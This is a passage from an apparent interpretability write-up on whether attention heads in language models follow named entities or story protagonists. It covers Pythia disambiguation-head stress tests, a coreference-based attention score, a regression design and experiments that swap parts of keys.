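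### Stress tests of heads in Pythia

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, ran tests of this kind on heads with a different function. They looked for heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word. For example, "lamb" means meat in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". A head that helps should attend from "lamb" to the cue, "marinated" or "friendly".

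The study used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, and focused on the versions with 14 million and 410 million parameters. It measured performance on 504 pairs of sentences by comparing each model's vectors for the ambiguous word with people's ratings of how related its two uses were. The vectors explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the 14M model and 52% for the 410M model.

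The researchers then looked for heads whose attention to the cue rose with performance during training. The 14M model had two, both in layer 3. At the end of training, head 2 gave the cue 0.76 of its attention on average. But in every sentence the cue was a modifier directly before the noun, so a head that simply attends to the previous word would also have qualified. The researchers therefore separately varied whether the cue was a modifier and whether it came directly before the noun.

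| Change | Example | Heads in the 14M model | Heads in the 410M model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue further from the noun | "friendly sort of lamb" | Head 1 still attended to the cue, but head 2 attended mainly to "of" | Several still attended to the cue |
| Cue is a verb or a noun | "He swung the bat", "The pond was drained" | Almost entirely different heads attended to verbs and to nouns | A few attended to both, with some preference for one |

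In the 14M model, head 2 depended on the cue's position, while head 1 was robust to distance but not to a change in part of speech, so neither was a general disambiguation head. In the 410M model, head 14 in layer 1 passed both tests. It also attended to the cue more than it usually did to the previous word.

Rivière and Trott then disabled heads by setting their query and key matrices to zero, so that the heads could no longer select words by content. In the 14M model, disabling the two heads removed 21 percentage points more of the original performance than disabling other heads in the same layer. In the 410M model, they disabled the six heads whose attention had been most robust. The difference averaged only 0.7 points across layers, and there was none in the layer where the model performed best.

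The heads with more general attention patterns had less effect on performance. The 410M model has 16 times as many heads, so others may do the same work. The ablations also used only the original sentences, because people had rated only those. The heads with more general patterns might matter more when the cue is a verb or is further from the noun.

Nine more training runs of the 14M model produced similar heads, but the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest.

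Rivière and Trott also leave open whether the heads respond to ambiguity. They suggest checking whether the heads attend from an unambiguous word, as in "marinated pork". Entity heads need an equivalent test that uses unnamed protagonists.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, came closer to separating a role from the word that fills it. They took everyday reasoning problems containing statements like "The painting is North of Ali" and wrote six versions of each, three with a different relation, such as "South of", and three with different content, such as a mountain instead of a painting. They replaced each head's output with its output from a changed version and measured the effect on the model's answer. Some heads were more sensitive to the relation and others to the content.

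One could sort entity heads by changing either an entity's role or how it is named, then comparing each head's output. This method couldn't show which property attracted the head's attention, because the output also depends on what the head copies.

### A score based on coreference

Invented stories may differ from the articles the summariser was trained on. A corpus version of the test would keep the real articles but replace the name tags with coreference chains, which link all mentions of the same thing. The trapped lion's chain would include "the lion", "the animal" and "it".

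Each mention should count only through its main word, so that long descriptions don't get extra credit. *Radar de Parité* (2023), which describes a system for measuring gender representation in French news, does this. It would reduce "the President of the Oil Company" to "President". If $M_e$ is the set of main words that refer to thing $e$ in an article of $N$ tokens, its coreference score is

$$\text{score}(e)=\frac{\sum_{j\in M_e}a_j}{|M_e|/N}$$

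A score of 1 means no preference. If 20 main words in the 400-word zoo article referred to the trapped lion, and a head gave them 20% of its attention, the score would be 4. NEP would count none of this attention.

Researchers would also need a measure of role that doesn't depend on the number of mentions. They could count an entity as a protagonist if the article's human-written summary mentions it. This is only an approximation, since a summary may also mention the setting.

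The tags for names must not depend on role. *Annotation Guidelines for Corpus Novelties* (2024), a manual for marking characters in novels, normally excludes descriptions such as "his wife". It makes an exception for characters who never get a proper name, such as the Judge, the Falcon and the Owl in *The Adventures of Pinocchio*. This exception makes sense for a list of characters, but in an experiment meant to separate role from category, it would make the category tags depend partly on role.

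A regression could then estimate both effects:

$$\ln \alpha_{t,j}=\mu_t+\beta_C N_j+\beta_R P_j+\beta_I N_jP_j+\gamma\cdot z_j+\varepsilon_{t,j}$$

Here $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight on word $j$ at output step $t$. $N_j$ is 1 for a name, $P_j$ is 1 for a mention of a protagonist, and each is otherwise 0. The list $z_j$ contains the rival properties: position, number of mentions, frequency, word pieces and animacy. Each step of each summary has its own constant $\mu_t$, which accounts for the softmax's normalisation. A $\beta_C$ of 0.7 would mean that a bystander's name gets about twice as much attention as a similar common noun for a bystander.

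The list should also record whether the summary word being generated refers to the same thing as word $j$. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) proposes that one head in a language model acts as a coreference map, in which each mention attends to earlier mentions of the same thing. Such a head would attend heavily to anything the text mentions repeatedly, even without a preference for protagonists.

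This version's main weakness is that names and protagonists overlap so much in the news. If the correlation $r$ between them were 0.9, the standard errors of both effects would grow by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or about 2.3, and the researchers would need about five times as many articles for the same precision. They could reduce the problem by comparing mentions within a coreference chain, such as "Ciro Esposito" and "a young Napoli fan", which refer to the same person. His importance to the story is constant, and only the naming differs. They could instead hold the name constant by comparing "Roma" in an article about the club with "Roma" in an article that mentions it in passing.

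### Swapping parts of a key

The two-by-two test and the regression only measure attention. An intervention on the keys would show more directly which property of a word makes the head attend to it.

Exchanging two whole keys in the summariser would be uninformative, because the two weights would change places whatever the keys contained. The researchers would have to exchange only the part linked to naming or role. They could estimate these parts from the average keys of the target word in the four versions of the stories:

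$$d_{\text{name}}=\frac{k_{NP}+k_{NB}}{2}-\frac{k_{UP}+k_{UB}}{2}\qquad d_{\text{role}}=\frac{k_{NP}+k_{UP}}{2}-\frac{k_{NB}+k_{UB}}{2}$$

In a story where an unnamed lion gets stuck while a visitor called Anna watches, adding $d_{\text{name}}$ to the key at "lion" and subtracting it from the key at "Anna" moves the name part to the lion. Subtracting $d_{\text{role}}$ from the key at "lion" and adding it to the key at "Anna" moves the protagonist part to Anna. With the earlier invented values, and ignoring softmax adjustments, the first two heads would respond as follows.

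| Invented head | Weights before | After moving the name part | After moving the role part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours names | "lion" 0.08, "Anna" 0.28 | "lion" 0.30, "Anna" 0.06 | "lion" 0.06, "Anna" 0.30 |
| Favours protagonists | "lion" 0.28, "Anna" 0.08 | "lion" 0.30, "Anna" 0.06 | "lion" 0.06, "Anna" 0.30 |

In the head that favours names, most of the attention shifts to the other token only when the name parts of the keys are swapped, and in the head that favours protagonists, only when the role parts are. Lee and colleagues have already swapped parts of keys this way in filter heads.

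An edit that changes nothing might have been too weak. Khan and colleagues removed a direction linked to names from Laya's vectors and saw no effect, but the edit was weaker than a random one, so we can conclude little from the result. Such experiments therefore need random edits of the same size for comparison.

The researchers would then check whether the next word also changes from "Anna" to "lion" or the reverse. Blocking attention wouldn't answer this. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) reports an experiment that stopped a head in the open model Qwen3-14B from attending to an earlier mention. The result shows that the head acts through that mention, but not whether the mention's identity matters.

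In a model like GPT-2, information about the lion may also have spread to other words. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B questions such as "Who is my friend?" after a sentence that named the friend. They stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position that produces the answer do so. Almost half the time, the model gave a different name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". With two of the five prompt templates, the answering position also attended much less to the name, and the model often failed to identify the person at all. Restoring that attention corrected nearly all of these failures.

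The other words had apparently helped direct attention to the name. A swap at "lion" alone could therefore fail because words such as "the animal" would still guide the query.

The choice of layer also matters if researchers swap the whole vector at a word rather than part of one head's key. When Khan and colleagues put the original vectors back at misplaced option names, they restored 93% of the correct option's lead at layer 12 but only 17% at layer 20. By layer 20, information about the names had already reached the markers where Laya computes its scores.

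A swapped vector also affects every head that attends to the word. *The Key Handoff* (2026) shows how to estimate how much of the effect of transplanting information between prompts comes from particular heads. One can insert only those heads' changed outputs into a normal run, or hold the heads at their normal outputs during the transplant. Eight heads accounted for most of the effect, although in one model, Granite-H, it was spread across more heads.

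### What each result would leave undecided

| Result | What it would leave undecided |
|---|---|
| Attention follows names only | Whether the head recognises typical names or relies on cues such as a missing "the", and whether the result extends to places and organisations |
| Attention follows protagonists only | Whether the head tracks the topic or the animal to which something happens, since these coincide in the stories |
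| Attention follows both | Whether the head combines the two properties or has separate functions in different texts |
| Attention follows neither | Whether the head tracks a property that the stories hold constant, such as the number of mentions |
| Attention changes sides but the output doesn't | Whether the model ignores what the head writes or other heads outweigh it |

The fourth result would be especially easy to misread, because a head that finds protagonists by their number of mentions could not use that cue in these stories. It would appear not to track role, even though it found the protagonist in most real articles.

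Khan and colleagues trained a version of Laya on examples that included some with option names moved to the wrong descriptions. When they moved names in the test, this version followed the name in only 10.9% of cases, compared with 58.8% for the version trained without such examples. When they blocked attention to the descriptions, however, versions trained this way followed the name 56–58% of the time. Attention to the names could still determine the answer, but the descriptions normally outweighed it. Similarly, if swapping the lion's key changed attention but not the summary, researchers would have to weaken the competing heads before concluding that the entity head has no influence.
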